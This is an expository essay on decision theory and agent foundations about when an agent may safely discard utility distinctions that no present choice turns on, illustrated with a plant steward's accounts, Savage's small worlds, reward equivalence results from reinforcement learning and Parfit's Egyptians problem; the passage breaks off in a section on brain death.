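# Keeping or discarding value distinctions that no present decision turns on

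## World models, utilities and coarse descriptions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a computer program. In most of the theory, an agent's values take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A distinction between two outcomes is idle if the function gives them different numbers but the difference affects no decision the agent can now make. Discarding an idle distinction would save memory and effort, but the distinction might become useful later if the agent gains new actions, forms a better picture of the world or thinks further about what it values. Whether to keep or discard such distinctions is a question for both decision theory and agent foundations, a younger field that studies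 mathematically how idealised reasoners would believe, value and choose.

### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows what an act will lead to, so it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In an example from *Decision Problems*, a traveller chooses between taking the bus and walking. The bus is worth 3 if traffic is light and 0 if it is heavy, each with probability 0.5. Walking is worth 1 either way. The expected utility of the bus is (3 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the traveller should take the bus.

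The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the usual way of assigning utilities with someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. Assigning them 1 and 5 instead gives Bangkok 4 and changes none of the person's choices. A gap between two utilities is therefore large or small only relative to other gaps on the same scale, which matters when judging whether a distinction is big enough to keep.

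### World models and cells

An agent needs a list of the ways things could be before it can assign probabilities or utilities. Its world model, or ontology, is the set of possible states it distinguishes, together with its beliefs about how they come about. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) shows what shortening this list involves in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He takes a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Every further egg would double the number. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen needs just two states. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete description of this smaller world, but it covers 2,048 states of the larger one. The smaller world still includes every state of the larger one and only ignores some of the differences between them.

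A description is coarse if it groups states or outcomes into cells and treats each cell as one. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) also uses cells, but to measure how much an AI system changes the world. It divides the possible worlds into small cells and treats any two worlds in the same cell as equivalent.

Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. In practice, people can enlarge their world only so far. An agent using the largest world would have to settle on one policy for the rest of its life, and people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way, so everyone works in small worlds. Savage admitted that he had no sharp general rule for choosing them and left the choice to judgement and experience.

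A single outcome in a small world can cover both better and worse futures. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible at the same price, or keep the money. He knows what he will have under each option, but not how valuable it will be to him. "Jones owns the convertible" covers futures with and without the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for, and the car is a good buy only if he gets that holiday. The thousand dollars will matter a great deal if someone in his family falls ill, and rather less if prices soar.

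This causes trouble for Savage's own theory, which works properly only if each outcome specifies everything that affects its value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than "I drink lemonade". It also has to include anything else the agent cares about, such as who they are with.

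### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed that requirement in a theory of 1965. Jeffrey gave values to propositions, and a proposition may be as vague or as detailed as one likes. "It is raining" is a proposition, and one can divide it coarsely, by whether we go to the beach, or finely, by how many millimetres fall in an hour. Take any proposition p and divide it into parts p₁, p₂, … that exclude one another and together exhaust it. Write Des for desirability, Jeffrey's word for value, and P(pᵢ | p) for the probability of a part given that p is true. Then

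Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ | p) + …

The value of a cell is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probability given the cell, so a cell is never better than its best part or worse than its worst. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum, and who should therefore rank "one or the other" somewhere between the two.

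Each part of p can be a final outcome or another cell whose value is an average over smaller parts. For a coherent agent, every way of dividing p gives p the same value. The weights depend on the agent's probabilities, so a cell's value can change when those probabilities change, even if the agent cares about exactly the same things as before.

The rest of this report uses the example of a steward who looks after two kinds of plants, valuing each plant of kind A at 10 and each plant of kind B at 2. The plants come in lots that are half A and half B, and the steward cannot separate the two kinds. A plant chosen at random from a lot is equally likely to be an A or a B, so a lot is worth (10 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 6 per plant.

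Now suppose the steward crosses out the 10 and the 2 and writes down only the 6. The steward can still choose correctly between a lot and something worth 5 or 7, and has one number to keep instead of two. But the steward can no longer tell which values produced the 6. They could have been 10 and 2, 12 and 0, 6 and 6, or 2 and 10, and in the last case B is the better plant. The 6 also depends on lots being half A and half B. If lots were three-quarters A, the original values would make them worth 8, and nobody could work that out from the 6 alone.

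### Why an agent might want fewer distinctions

An agent can easily keep two numbers. The pressure to simplify comes from larger utility functions and, above all, from changes in world models. An agent may define its goals in terms of one model, replace that model with a better one, and find that the goals no longer clearly refer to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states it should want.

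One solution is to define utility entirely over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because those who build an agent care about changes in the world, and an input signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent therefore has to translate its utility function from the old model to the new one. De Blanc proposes matching the states of the two models by their behaviour, but concedes that this takes too much computation when the models are large.

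This suggests a plausible argument for discarding distinctions, though de Blanc's paper supports it only indirectly. An agent with fewer separate values has fewer to carry across to a new model, so a simpler utility function should survive the change more easily. But most of the computation in de Blanc's method goes into matching the two models, and that match does not depend on the utilities. A simpler utility function would reduce this computation only if it also let the agent use a smaller model.

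### Utility on worlds and utility on events

What the steward gives up by keeping only the 6 depends on what a utility function takes as its input. Many people who use expected utility theory assume, often without saying so, that utility belongs to complete worlds. Abram Demski (2020) describes this view, which he calls "reductive utility", and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe. The agent's preferences give each world a number, which some computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. The value of anything smaller than a world, such as getting a plant from a lot, is then an average over all the worlds in which it happens.

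The view requires a lot of the utility function. If worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a procedure for finding beauty among the quarks. Demski's main objection, though, is to the requirement that the function be a computer program. A program that finishes has read only finitely many facts about a world, so the facts it has not read can make almost no difference to its answer. Some simple preferences break this condition. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program can go through the history of the world day by day and stop when it finds a press, but if there is no press it searches for ever. This preference is therefore not a computable function of worlds.

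Demski prefers to start from events. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory. In the resulting Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns utilities directly to events, which are not built from complete worlds. It can always split an event further, if only by adding how some coin would land. The agent only has to evaluate the events it can think about and keep those values consistent with one another by the averaging rule.

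The button is then manageable. Say the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to pressing on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press it falls to about −3.3, and after two days to −6. Each step is easy arithmetic, and at no point does the agent have to find out whether the press ever comes. (An agent with these values would of course press the button at once.)

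A reviewer commenting on Demski's essay agrees that an agent should be able to value things like human welfare without first knowing microscopic physics, but thinks the event view offers only a hint of how. The reviewer says it leaves open what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their values when it learns something. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. Probabilities can be hard to calculate too. If the agent presses the button on the day that a randomly chosen computer program halts, no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary accuracy the chance that it ever presses the button.

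Discarding a distinction is a different operation on each view. If utility belongs to worlds, every world has a number, whether or not the agent ever uses it, and discarding a distinction means overwriting some of these numbers. The compressed utility function lowers worlds in which the steward's plant is an A from 10 to 6 and raises worlds in which it is a B from 2 to 6, so the two kinds are equal in value.

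If utility belongs to events, the steward can keep a value for "a plant from a lot" and have none for "a plant of kind A from a lot". London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model agents with limited powers of thought in roughly this way, giving them utilities for only a coarse selection of propositions. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. Neither has yet noticed that "divide the orange" covers several arrangements, including the one that suits both of them best, in which the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. They have no view about these arrangements yet, which is different from being indifferent between them.

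When such an agent splits a coarse event, London and Mohseni require the event's old value to equal the average value the agent expected its parts to have. A stored 6 for an even mixture is compatible with 10 and 2, with 7 and 5, and with 2 and 10, whereas overwriting the values assigned to worlds fixes the pair at 6 and 6. The steward's case differs because London and Mohseni's agents have never considered the finer propositions and have neither values nor probabilities for them, while the steward once knew what each kind was worth and may still believe that lots are half A and half B. After discarding the separate values, the steward would have to work out the 10 and the 2 again.

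## What makes a value distinction idle, and why discarding it looks safe

As long as the steward deals only in whole lots, keeping the 10 and the 2 instead of the 6 changes no choice. Whether the steward can safely discard both numbers depends on which choices count, so it helps to define idleness exactly first.

### A definition of idleness

A policy is a plan that fixes what the agent will do in every situation it can tell apart from others. A person who has seen a weather forecast has more policies to choose from than a person who has not, because only someone who has seen the forecast can follow the plan "carry an umbrella if the forecast is for rain".

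A value distinction divides a cell into parts that the agent values differently. The distinction is idle if the agent could replace those values with a single value and still rank all its available policies in the same order, and live otherwise. The single value should be the average of the old values, weighted by the agent's present probabilities, which for the steward is 6. If the steward had written down 9 instead, a plant from a lot would wrongly rank above an alternative worth 7.

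Discarding an idle distinction should preserve the order of all policies, not just which one is best, because the best policy may turn out to be unavailable and the agent then needs to know which comes next. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason from reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Reward here plays the role of utility, and the program receives it step by step. Such a program may never find the best policy, so the researchers think it prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

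### Averaging within a cell

Take a cell C with two parts, A and B, worth a and b. Under a policy π, the outcome falls in C with probability P(C), and if it does, it falls in A with probability q. Let R be what the outcomes outside C contribute. Then

EU(π) = R + P(C) · [q·a + (1 − q)·b].

R and P(C) can differ from policy to policy. But if q, the share of A within the cell, is the same under every available policy, the expression in square brackets is a fixed number, m. If we replace both a and b with m, the brackets contain q·m + (1 − q)·m, which is still m. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, so the ranking cannot change. The same proof works for a cell with any number of parts.

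Suppose a frost is coming, and the steward has time either to cover 30 plants or to cover 20 and mend a greenhouse pane, a repair worth 50. Covering 30 plants saves 15 of each kind on average, worth 150 + 30 = 180. The other plan is worth 100 + 20 + 50 = 170. A steward who knows only the average value of 6 per plant gets the same totals, 30 × 6 = 180 and 20 × 6 + 50 = 170.

The distinction is live if the steward could instead cover 25 plants in a shed whose lots are three-quarters A. Those plants are worth 8 each on average, or 200 in all, which makes this the best of the three plans. A steward who values every plant at 6 would value this plan at 150 and rank it last.

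A constant share guarantees that a distinction is idle, but a distinction can be idle without one. If the share of A among the 20 plants were 0.55 instead of 0.5, they would be worth 6.4 each, and the second plan would come to 178. That is still less than 180, so the ranking stays the same, but only because the gap between the plans is wide enough. Distinctions like this can be safe to discard one at a time but unsafe to discard together. Suppose one option is worth 10 and its rival 9, and discarding either of two distinctions lowers the better option's score by 0.6. It still wins after one discard, 9.4 to 9, but loses after both, 8.8 to 9. This cannot happen with exactly constant shares, because no discard changes any expected utility.

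A similar result to the averaging one holds in reinforcement learning, where the reward for a step can depend on which state the step leads to. Skalse and colleagues show that these rewards can be changed freely as long as each action keeps the same expected reward in each state. If an action is equally likely to lead to a reward of 10 or 2, those rewards can be changed to 6 and 6, or to 14 and −2. A step that can never happen can have any reward. They call this redistribution, and replacing values with their average is a special case of it.

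A theorem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) completes the list of harmless changes. In a fixed environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of redistribution, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts each later step. The agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so along any path everything cancels except the amount lost on leaving the starting state, which no policy can change. A reward function can therefore give a large reward for reaching a landmark without that reward ever affecting which policy is better.

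### Dropping a separate term

Some features add to or subtract from utility by the same amount whatever else is true. Suppose the steward is also glad when the wild orchids on an unreachable island are in flower. Their flowering is worth 4 and has probability 1/4, so it adds an expected 1 to every plan. The two frost plans are then worth 181 and 171 instead of 180 and 170. The difference is still 10, so the steward can leave the orchids out of the calculation without affecting the choice.

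In general, suppose utility is V + w, where w depends only on the feature in question and V on everything else. If no policy changes the feature's probability, w has the same expected value, c, under every policy. Each policy's expected utility is then the expected value of V plus c, so c cancels in any comparison between policies. Dropping w shifts every expected utility by the same amount, which only moves the arbitrary zero of the utility scale.

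Equal expected value under every policy is also necessary if an agent must be able to drop the term whatever else it cares about. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. If an agent values nothing else, all its policies tie. If adding the term never changes an ordering, the policies must still tie afterwards, so the term must have the same expected value under all of them.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for decisions that unfold over many steps. One of their examples is a mobile phone network that tries to keep down the number of customers with a slow connection. That number depends largely on how many people are using their phones and where, which the network cannot influence. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on such outside factors and a remainder,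 a policy that is best for the remainder is best overall. The remainder may still depend on the outside factors, so a network that drops the part of the reward that depends only on demand may still need to know the demand to choose its settings.

The phrase "no policy changes its probability" also glosses over a dispute in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the dispute with Newcomb's problem. An agent receives a closed box and may also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor, who is usually right, has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would refuse the open one, and nothing otherwise. If utility is proportional to money, the contents of the closed box are a separate term in the agent's utility, since the agent gets them either way.

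Causal decision theorists drop the million from the comparison because the choice cannot alter what is already in the box, so they conclude that the agent should take the extra thousand. Evidential decision theorists, Jeffrey among them, weight the million by its probability given the choice. If that probability is 0.9 for an agent who refuses the open box and 0.1 for one who takes it, then by their calculation refusing is worth 900,000 and taking is worth 101,000, and dropping the million would reverse the ranking. The two theories agree whenever the agent's choice is no evidence about the state of the world, as in the steward's case.

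### Why "no action can affect it" is not enough

It is tempting to shorten all this to a simple rule: if nothing the agent does can affect a feature, the agent can ignore it. The weather is a counterexample. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
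| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that sees the weather before going out carries the umbrella in rain and leaves it in dry weather, for an average of (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.5) = 7.5. An agent that has merged rain and dry keeps only the average for each action, 5.5 for carrying the umbrella and 5 for leaving it. It carries the umbrella every day and averages 5.5, even if it can see the weather before going out.

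Neither proof covers this case. The averaging result concerns the share of rainy days within each cell, here "days with the umbrella" and "days without". That share depends on the policy, even though half of all days are rainy whatever the agent does. Half the umbrella days are rainy under "always carry", but all of them are under "carry if it rains". Rain is also not a separate term, since it lowers the payoff by 1 with an umbrella and by 10 without. If it lowered the payoff by 1 either way, say from 10 to 9 without the umbrella, leaving the umbrella at home would be better by 4 in any weather and the agent could forget about rain.

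An agent that cannot see the weather can only choose one of two fixed policies or a random mixture of them, and carrying wins by 5.5 to 5 whether or not the agent keeps the distinction. The distinction is therefore idle for this agent, but not for one that can see outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from which this example is adapted, defines a state as something outside the agent's control that influences the outcome. If being outside the agent's control made a thing idle, no agent would need to distinguish between states.

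Whether a distinction is safe to discard also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that try to have as much influence as possible over their surroundings. They prove that such an agent will treat two states as the same destination if every policy reaches them in the same ratio. Their example is a spot next to a door that is open half the time and locked otherwise, however the agent gets there. But an open door leads to places that a locked one does not, so the agents in their theory represent the two states separately as starting points for further action. The averaging result is safe to apply to such a cell only if the agent takes no further action from there, or if the policies being compared include whatever it would do next.

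Bastankhah and colleagues sort the features of a world into those the agent can control, those it cannot control but which affect what its actions do, and those it canncontrol and which have no such effect. Rain belongs to the second group, and so, in a way, does a destination. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal it cannot move. A description of the world that records only what the agent can influence will leave the goal out. In a small example from *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), an agent relying on this kind of description earned 0.5 when it could have earned 1.

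*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports an experiment in which learning systems discarded a distinction that reward depended on, without being told to. Pendharkar trained the systems on small grey pictures with a patch in one corner that took one of two values. The value changed at random from step to step and no action influenced it, but an action earned a reward only if it matched the patch. The systems learned to predict their own next internal summary of the picture. Pendharkar then tried to read the patch's value off the summaries and was right 51% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. Three variants that also used information about the agent's actions reached 52%. Making the summaries 64 times larger raised the original 51% to only 56%.

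When the training also included the reward, the reading was right every time, and the same method ignored patches that had no bearing on reward. With rewards on only 2% of the steps, the reading was right 77% of the time. Pendharkar chose artificial settings to demonstrate that the failure exists and why, so the results are not evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. They do show that the systems had plenty of room for the patch and dropped it because they were trained to predict, and the patch was unpredictable.

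### The ancient Egyptians

Total utilitarians judge a population by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On the average view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Jeff McMahan raised this problem in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave it its best-known form in 1984, as Tarsney, Geruso and Spears recount in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023).

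Suppose there were 10 ancient Egyptians, there are 10 people alive now with a wellbeing of 50 each, and a couple could have a child with a wellbeing of 60. The child would affect nobody else.

| | Egyptians at 30 each | Egyptians at 90 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the child | 40 | 70 |
| Average with the child | 40.95 | 69.52 |
| Total without the child | 800 | 1,400 |
| Total with the child | 860 | 1,460 |

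The child adds 60 to the total in both columns, so a total utilitarian can ignore the Egyptians. For an average utilitarian, the child improves things if the Egyptians were badly off and makes things worse if they were well off, even though nobody can do anything for the Egyptians now.

As with the weather, it matters what can be found out before choosing. If the couple think both columns equally likely, having the child raises the expected average by about 0.24, and average utilitarianism recommends it. If an archaeologist could settle the question first, they would have the child only if the Egyptians turned out to have been badly off, and the expected gain would double to about 0.48. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children, and took this as a reason to reject the average view. Whether or not he was right, the example shows that telling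 whether a distinction is idle requires knowing the form of the agent's values as well as what the agent can affect. An agent undecided between the total and the average view does not know whether differences in the Egyptians' welfare are idle.

Separability is the property that lets us ignore the Egyptians. The textbook chapter *Separability* explains it with flats that differ in size, location and rent. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of two flats never depends on the features they have in common. If someone prefers a large central flat to a small one by the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400, their preferences are not strongly separable. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, when at least three features matter, complete and consistent preferences can be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, if and only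 if they are strongly separable.

Total utilitarianism is separable between people. Tarsney and colleagues explain that two related theories are too: critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a new life only by how far its wellbeing exceeds a fixed level, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. They also consider a compromise, proposed by the philosopher Kalle Grill, that averages wellbeing within each generation and then adds the averages. Under this compromise, the Egyptians' wellbeing has no bearing on our decisions, but it still bears on those of an ancient Mesoamerican of the same generation, who had no means of knowing that Egypt existed. Our own decisions would likewise still depend on the wellbeing of any aliens of our generation, even in a galaxy too far away to contact.

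Tarsney and colleagues do not think that every failure of separability is absurd. If inequality within a community is bad, it seems reasonable for the neighbours' wellbeing to affect whether to have a child who would be much worse off than they are. An agent that values equality in this way has to keep distinctions about its neighbours' wellbeing that it could drop for strangers.

### Indifference, unseen differences, long shots and open questions

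An indifferent steward would value both kinds at 6 and would have no use for a way of telling them apart. The steward who values kind A at 10 and the other kind at 2 would give up as much as 4 to exchange a random plant for one of kind A. Nobody offers that exchange, so the two stewards act alike. If the second steward discarded the distinction, they would value both kinds at 6, as the first does.

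A distinction need not be idle just because nobody can observe the difference. Suppose the steward posts a packet of seeds to a garden abroad and will never hear what came up. Choosing a packet of A over a packet of B is still worth 8 per plant to someone who cares about the plants themselves. Conversely, the steward may be able to tell the plants apart by their flowers but have no way to treat them differently. An observation makes a distinction live only if someone can use it in a later choice.

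Discarding whatever is improbable would also be a mistake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 200,000 lowers a plan's expected utility by 20, enough to reverse the ranking of the two frost plans. The difference between A and B, however, is idle even though it appears in every lot the steward handles.

Finally, the steward may not have decided what a plant is worth. If B is worth 2 and the steward thinks further reflection is equally likely to put A at 10 or 4, a lot is worth either 6 or 3 per plant, and 4.5 on average. If the alternative is worth 7, the steward can leave the question open, because the alternative is better in both cases. If it is worth 5, settling the question first could change the decision.

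### The argument for discarding

With these cases out of the way, the argument for discarding is short:

1. Discarding an idle distinction does not change the ranking of any available policies.
2. Keeping the distinction costs something.
3. Nothing else counts for or against keeping it.

So the agent should discard it.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and the two proofs describe common situations in which a distinction is idle. But an agent cannot learn from the proofs that it is in one of those situations. To apply the averaging result, the agent needs to know that the share is constant under every policy open to it, and someone who has never thought of looking out of the window could easily get this wrong.

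Premise 2 is usually true, but the cost varies a great deal. *Separability* includes an exercise about an agent that cares about ten independent propositions. They can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case the agent has to store a value for each. If its values are a sum of separate terms, ten numbers will do, one for what each proposition adds when it is true. Dropping one proposition therefore saves 512 numbers in the worst case and a single number in the separable case. A separate term is the easiest kind of distinction to prove idle, but it is also the cheapest to keep. (An agent with a hard limit on storage may have to give up live distinctions as well.)

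Keeping a term can also slow down learning. An agent that estimates a policy's value by trying it out has to average away all the random variation in its rewards, including variation it can't influence. Dietterich and colleagues derive a number of trials for a given accuracy that is proportional to the variance, a measure of how widely the results scatter. If the part the agent influences has a variance of 4 and an unrelated outside term has a variance of 12, keeping the term raises the total variance from 4 to 16, which means four times as many trials.

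But they also find an exception. If the outside term tends to be high when the rest is low, the two partly cancel. With variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1, the sum has a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and the agent learns faster with the useless term than without it. So premise 2 needs checking case by case, though a defender of discarding can restrict the argument to distinctions that do have a drawback.

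The argument depends mostly on premise 3. One can defend that premise by saying that a utility function is a tool for choosing, and that if two tools always give the same result, one should use whichever takes fewer resources. Decision theorists already treat the choice of scale for a utility function as meaningless, and one might treat idle distinctions the same way.

This comparison is flawed because rescaling preserves an agent's preferences between all possible options, including those nobody will ever offer, while discarding preserves only preferences between the options now available. Decision theorists need the wider set to define utility. The earlier example set the traveller's utility for Bangkok at 3/4 by comparing it with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that no travel agent sells. If preferences between all possible options count, a steward with values of 10 and 2 has different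 preferences from one with values of 6 and 6, so discarding the distinction changes what the steward wants.

### Quine's remark

A defender of premise 3 might answer that preferences about choices nobody faces matter little. A remark by the philosopher W. V. Quine supports this answer. He was sceptical about using science fiction to find out what makes someone the same person over time. He thought that asking what sameness "logically requires" in circumstances that have never arisen assumes that words have some logical force beyond what past needs have given them. One could similarly argue about values that a number attached to a choice that has never come up serves no need, so the agent loses nothing by deleting it.

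Parfit, who relied on such cases himself, replied that people tend to react to them with strong beliefs about themselves, not about words. In one of his examples, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars, and people who imagine this tend to feel strongly about whether the traveller survives. The steward may likewise have a firm view about which kind of plant is better without ever having had to choose between them.

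Quine's remark also supports the argument for discarding less well than it first appears to. He spoke of past needs, and a distinction that is idle now may once have been needed. Perhaps the steward used to buy the two kinds separately and learned from experience that A was worth five times as much as B. Those numbers would then meet Quine's own standard. If the numbers had no basis, the steward would have reason to hold no opinion about how A compares with B. But a utility function over worlds that assigns 6 to both kinds treats them as equally good, and no past need supports that either. Quine's point fits better with the event view, on which the steward can value a lot at 6 and leave the two kinds without values.

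### The weak premise

Premise 1 covers only the policies available now, ranked by the agent's present beliefs and values. The argument is weakest at premise 3, which assumes that nothing else needs considering. An idle distinction between plants A and B can come to matter to a steward's decisions when the steward's available actions, beliefs or values change. The steward might acquire a way of sorting plants, which makes new actions possible. They might learn that lots from the north field are three-quarters A, and can then use that belief to choose between fields. Or they might come to value having some of each kind, so that a plant's worth depends on what else is in the garden.

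Bastankhah and colleagues make the same point about describing the world only as finely as the current reward requires. Such a description can leave out features that the agent would need for another task. Skalse and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the probabilities with which an action leads to different states have changed. Then, for any value, some reward function that was equivalent to the true one under the old probabilities gives the action exactly that value under the new ones.

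The steward's 6, for instance, is also the average of 1,006 and −994. With those values, a plant from a lot that is three-quarters A would be worth 506 instead of 8, so the 6 could be off by any amount.

The argument for discarding works only if we also assume that the agent's actions, beliefs and values will stay the same, or that the agent could recover the old values with little effort if they changed.

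## When a new action separates what was merged

Until now the steward could not buy one kind of plant without the other. Suppose the nursery that supplies the lots buys a sorting machine and offers plants of kind A only, for a charge that the steward counts as a cost of 3 per plant. A steward who has kept the values 10 and 2 calculates that a sorted plant is worth 10 − 3 = 7, more than the 6 for a plant from an ordinary lot, and orders sorted plants. A compressed steward, who has kept only the 6, gives every plant that value and so calculates that a sorted plant is worth 6 − 3 = 3. The compressed steward keeps buying ordinary lots and forgoes 1 per plant.

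Sorting also leaves the nursery with a pile of B plants. A trader buys them and offers them to the steward in place of ordinary lots, with a bonus worth 1 per plant. Each plant with its bonus is worth 2 + 1 = 3, but the compressed steward values it at 6 + 1 = 7, accepts the offer, and loses 3 per plant.

| Option | Value per plant, using 10 and 2 | Value per plant, using only the 6 |
|---|---|---|
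| Sorted A, at a cost of 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Ordinary lot | 6 | 6 |
| B, with a bonus of 1 | 3 | 7 |

The two columns rank the options in opposite orders. If the nursery and the trader make their offers on the same day, the compressed steward picks the worst of the three options and loses 4. It can also choose wrongly at other prices. It refuses to pay anything for sorting, which is right only if the charge is above 4, and accepts B plants for any bonus, which is right only if the bonus is above 4.

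### How much one choice can cost

Suppose an agent has merged two outcomes worth a and b, where a is the larger, and has stored some value m between them. It now underrates the better outcome by a − m and overrates the worse one by m − b. Those are also the largest errors it can make about any option, since an option can do no more than lead to one of the two outcomes for certain. The agent takes a worse option over a better one only if the worse one looks at least as good, so the two errors together have to cover the true difference between them:

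loss ≤ (a − m) + (m − b) = a − b.

The loss from one choice therefore can't exceed the gap between the merged values, which is 8 for the steward, but it can come arbitrarily close. If the steward can have either an A plant or a B plant with a bonus of 0.01, the compressed values are 6 and 6.01. The compressed steward takes the B plant, which is worth 2.01, over the A plant, which is worth 10, and loses 7.99.

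The stored value m cancels out of the bound, so in the worst case storing the average protects no better than storing any other number from 2 to 10. The average does help if one of the options is an ordinary lot, because 6 is its correct value, and the steward can then lose at most 4.

The bound covers only one choice about one plant. An order for 30 plants could lose nearly 240, and the steward might place the same order every year. The bound also covers only one merged pair. Suppose an agent has merged outcomes worth 18 and 8, in a ratio of one to nine, and separately merged outcomes worth 10 and 0, in a ratio of nine to one. Both averages are 9, so the agent values all four outcomes equally. If it is offered either the 18 or the 0 plus a tiny bonus, it will take the 0 and lose almost 18, even though the outcomes within each pair differ by no more than 10.

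### Why the agent does not notice

The compressed steward's figures show no loss. They count each plant from the trader as 6 and add 1 for the bonus, while an ordinary lot would have brought only 6. Rechecking the accounts would not help, because they use the same figures. A false belief is easier to catch, since a steward who thought that lots were three-quarters A could count the plants and find out otherwise. Counting the plants does not show what a plant of each kind is worth.

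Checking the compressed steward's preferences for consistency would not reveal the mistake either. Economists often test for irrational preferences by asking whether a trader could lead someone through a series of exchanges back to where they started, taking a little money each time. The compressed steward would refuse such a series, but would swap a hundred A plants for a hundred B plants and a bonus of 1 each, at a loss of 700.

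*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that is better placed to handle a new action. In the paper's example, the learner is a barley farmer who knows about grain varieties and fertiliser. One season many of the crops are deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus caused this and that fungicide would prevent it. The learner now has to add the fungus to its model of the world and fungicide to its possible actions, and work out how both affect its rewards. Until then, it follows a principle of minimality, which allows two states to have different payoffs only when there is evidence that they do.

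Minimality looks much like a policy of discarding idle distinctions, and in simulations the learner still reached the best policy after starting out unaware of things that mattered. But this learner gets an external reward after every harvest, so a bad merger eventually leads to a reward that its model did not predict. It also has an expert whose advice is always sincere, competent and relevant. The compressed steward has neither. A human steward might feel disappointed by a bed of B plants, which would be a hint that the 6 was wrong. An agent whose stored utility function is the only record of its values has nothing to check the 6 against.

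### Death and motherhood

Before mechanical ventilation, someone whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped too. Doctors had no need to decide how to treat a patient with a beating heart and a brain beyond recovery until ventilators and better resuscitation produced such patients. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, partly because of the burden these cases placed on the patients, their families, hospitals, and other people who needed the beds.

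Heart transplants made the question more pressing. The encyclopaedia article *Redefining Death* recounts that after the first successful transplant, patients on life support became possible donors, and doctors had to be sure a patient was dead before removing the heart. Doctors could now continue life support, stop it, or take the heart, but the old rule that a person with a heartbeat is alive did not distinguish patients who might recover from those who never would.

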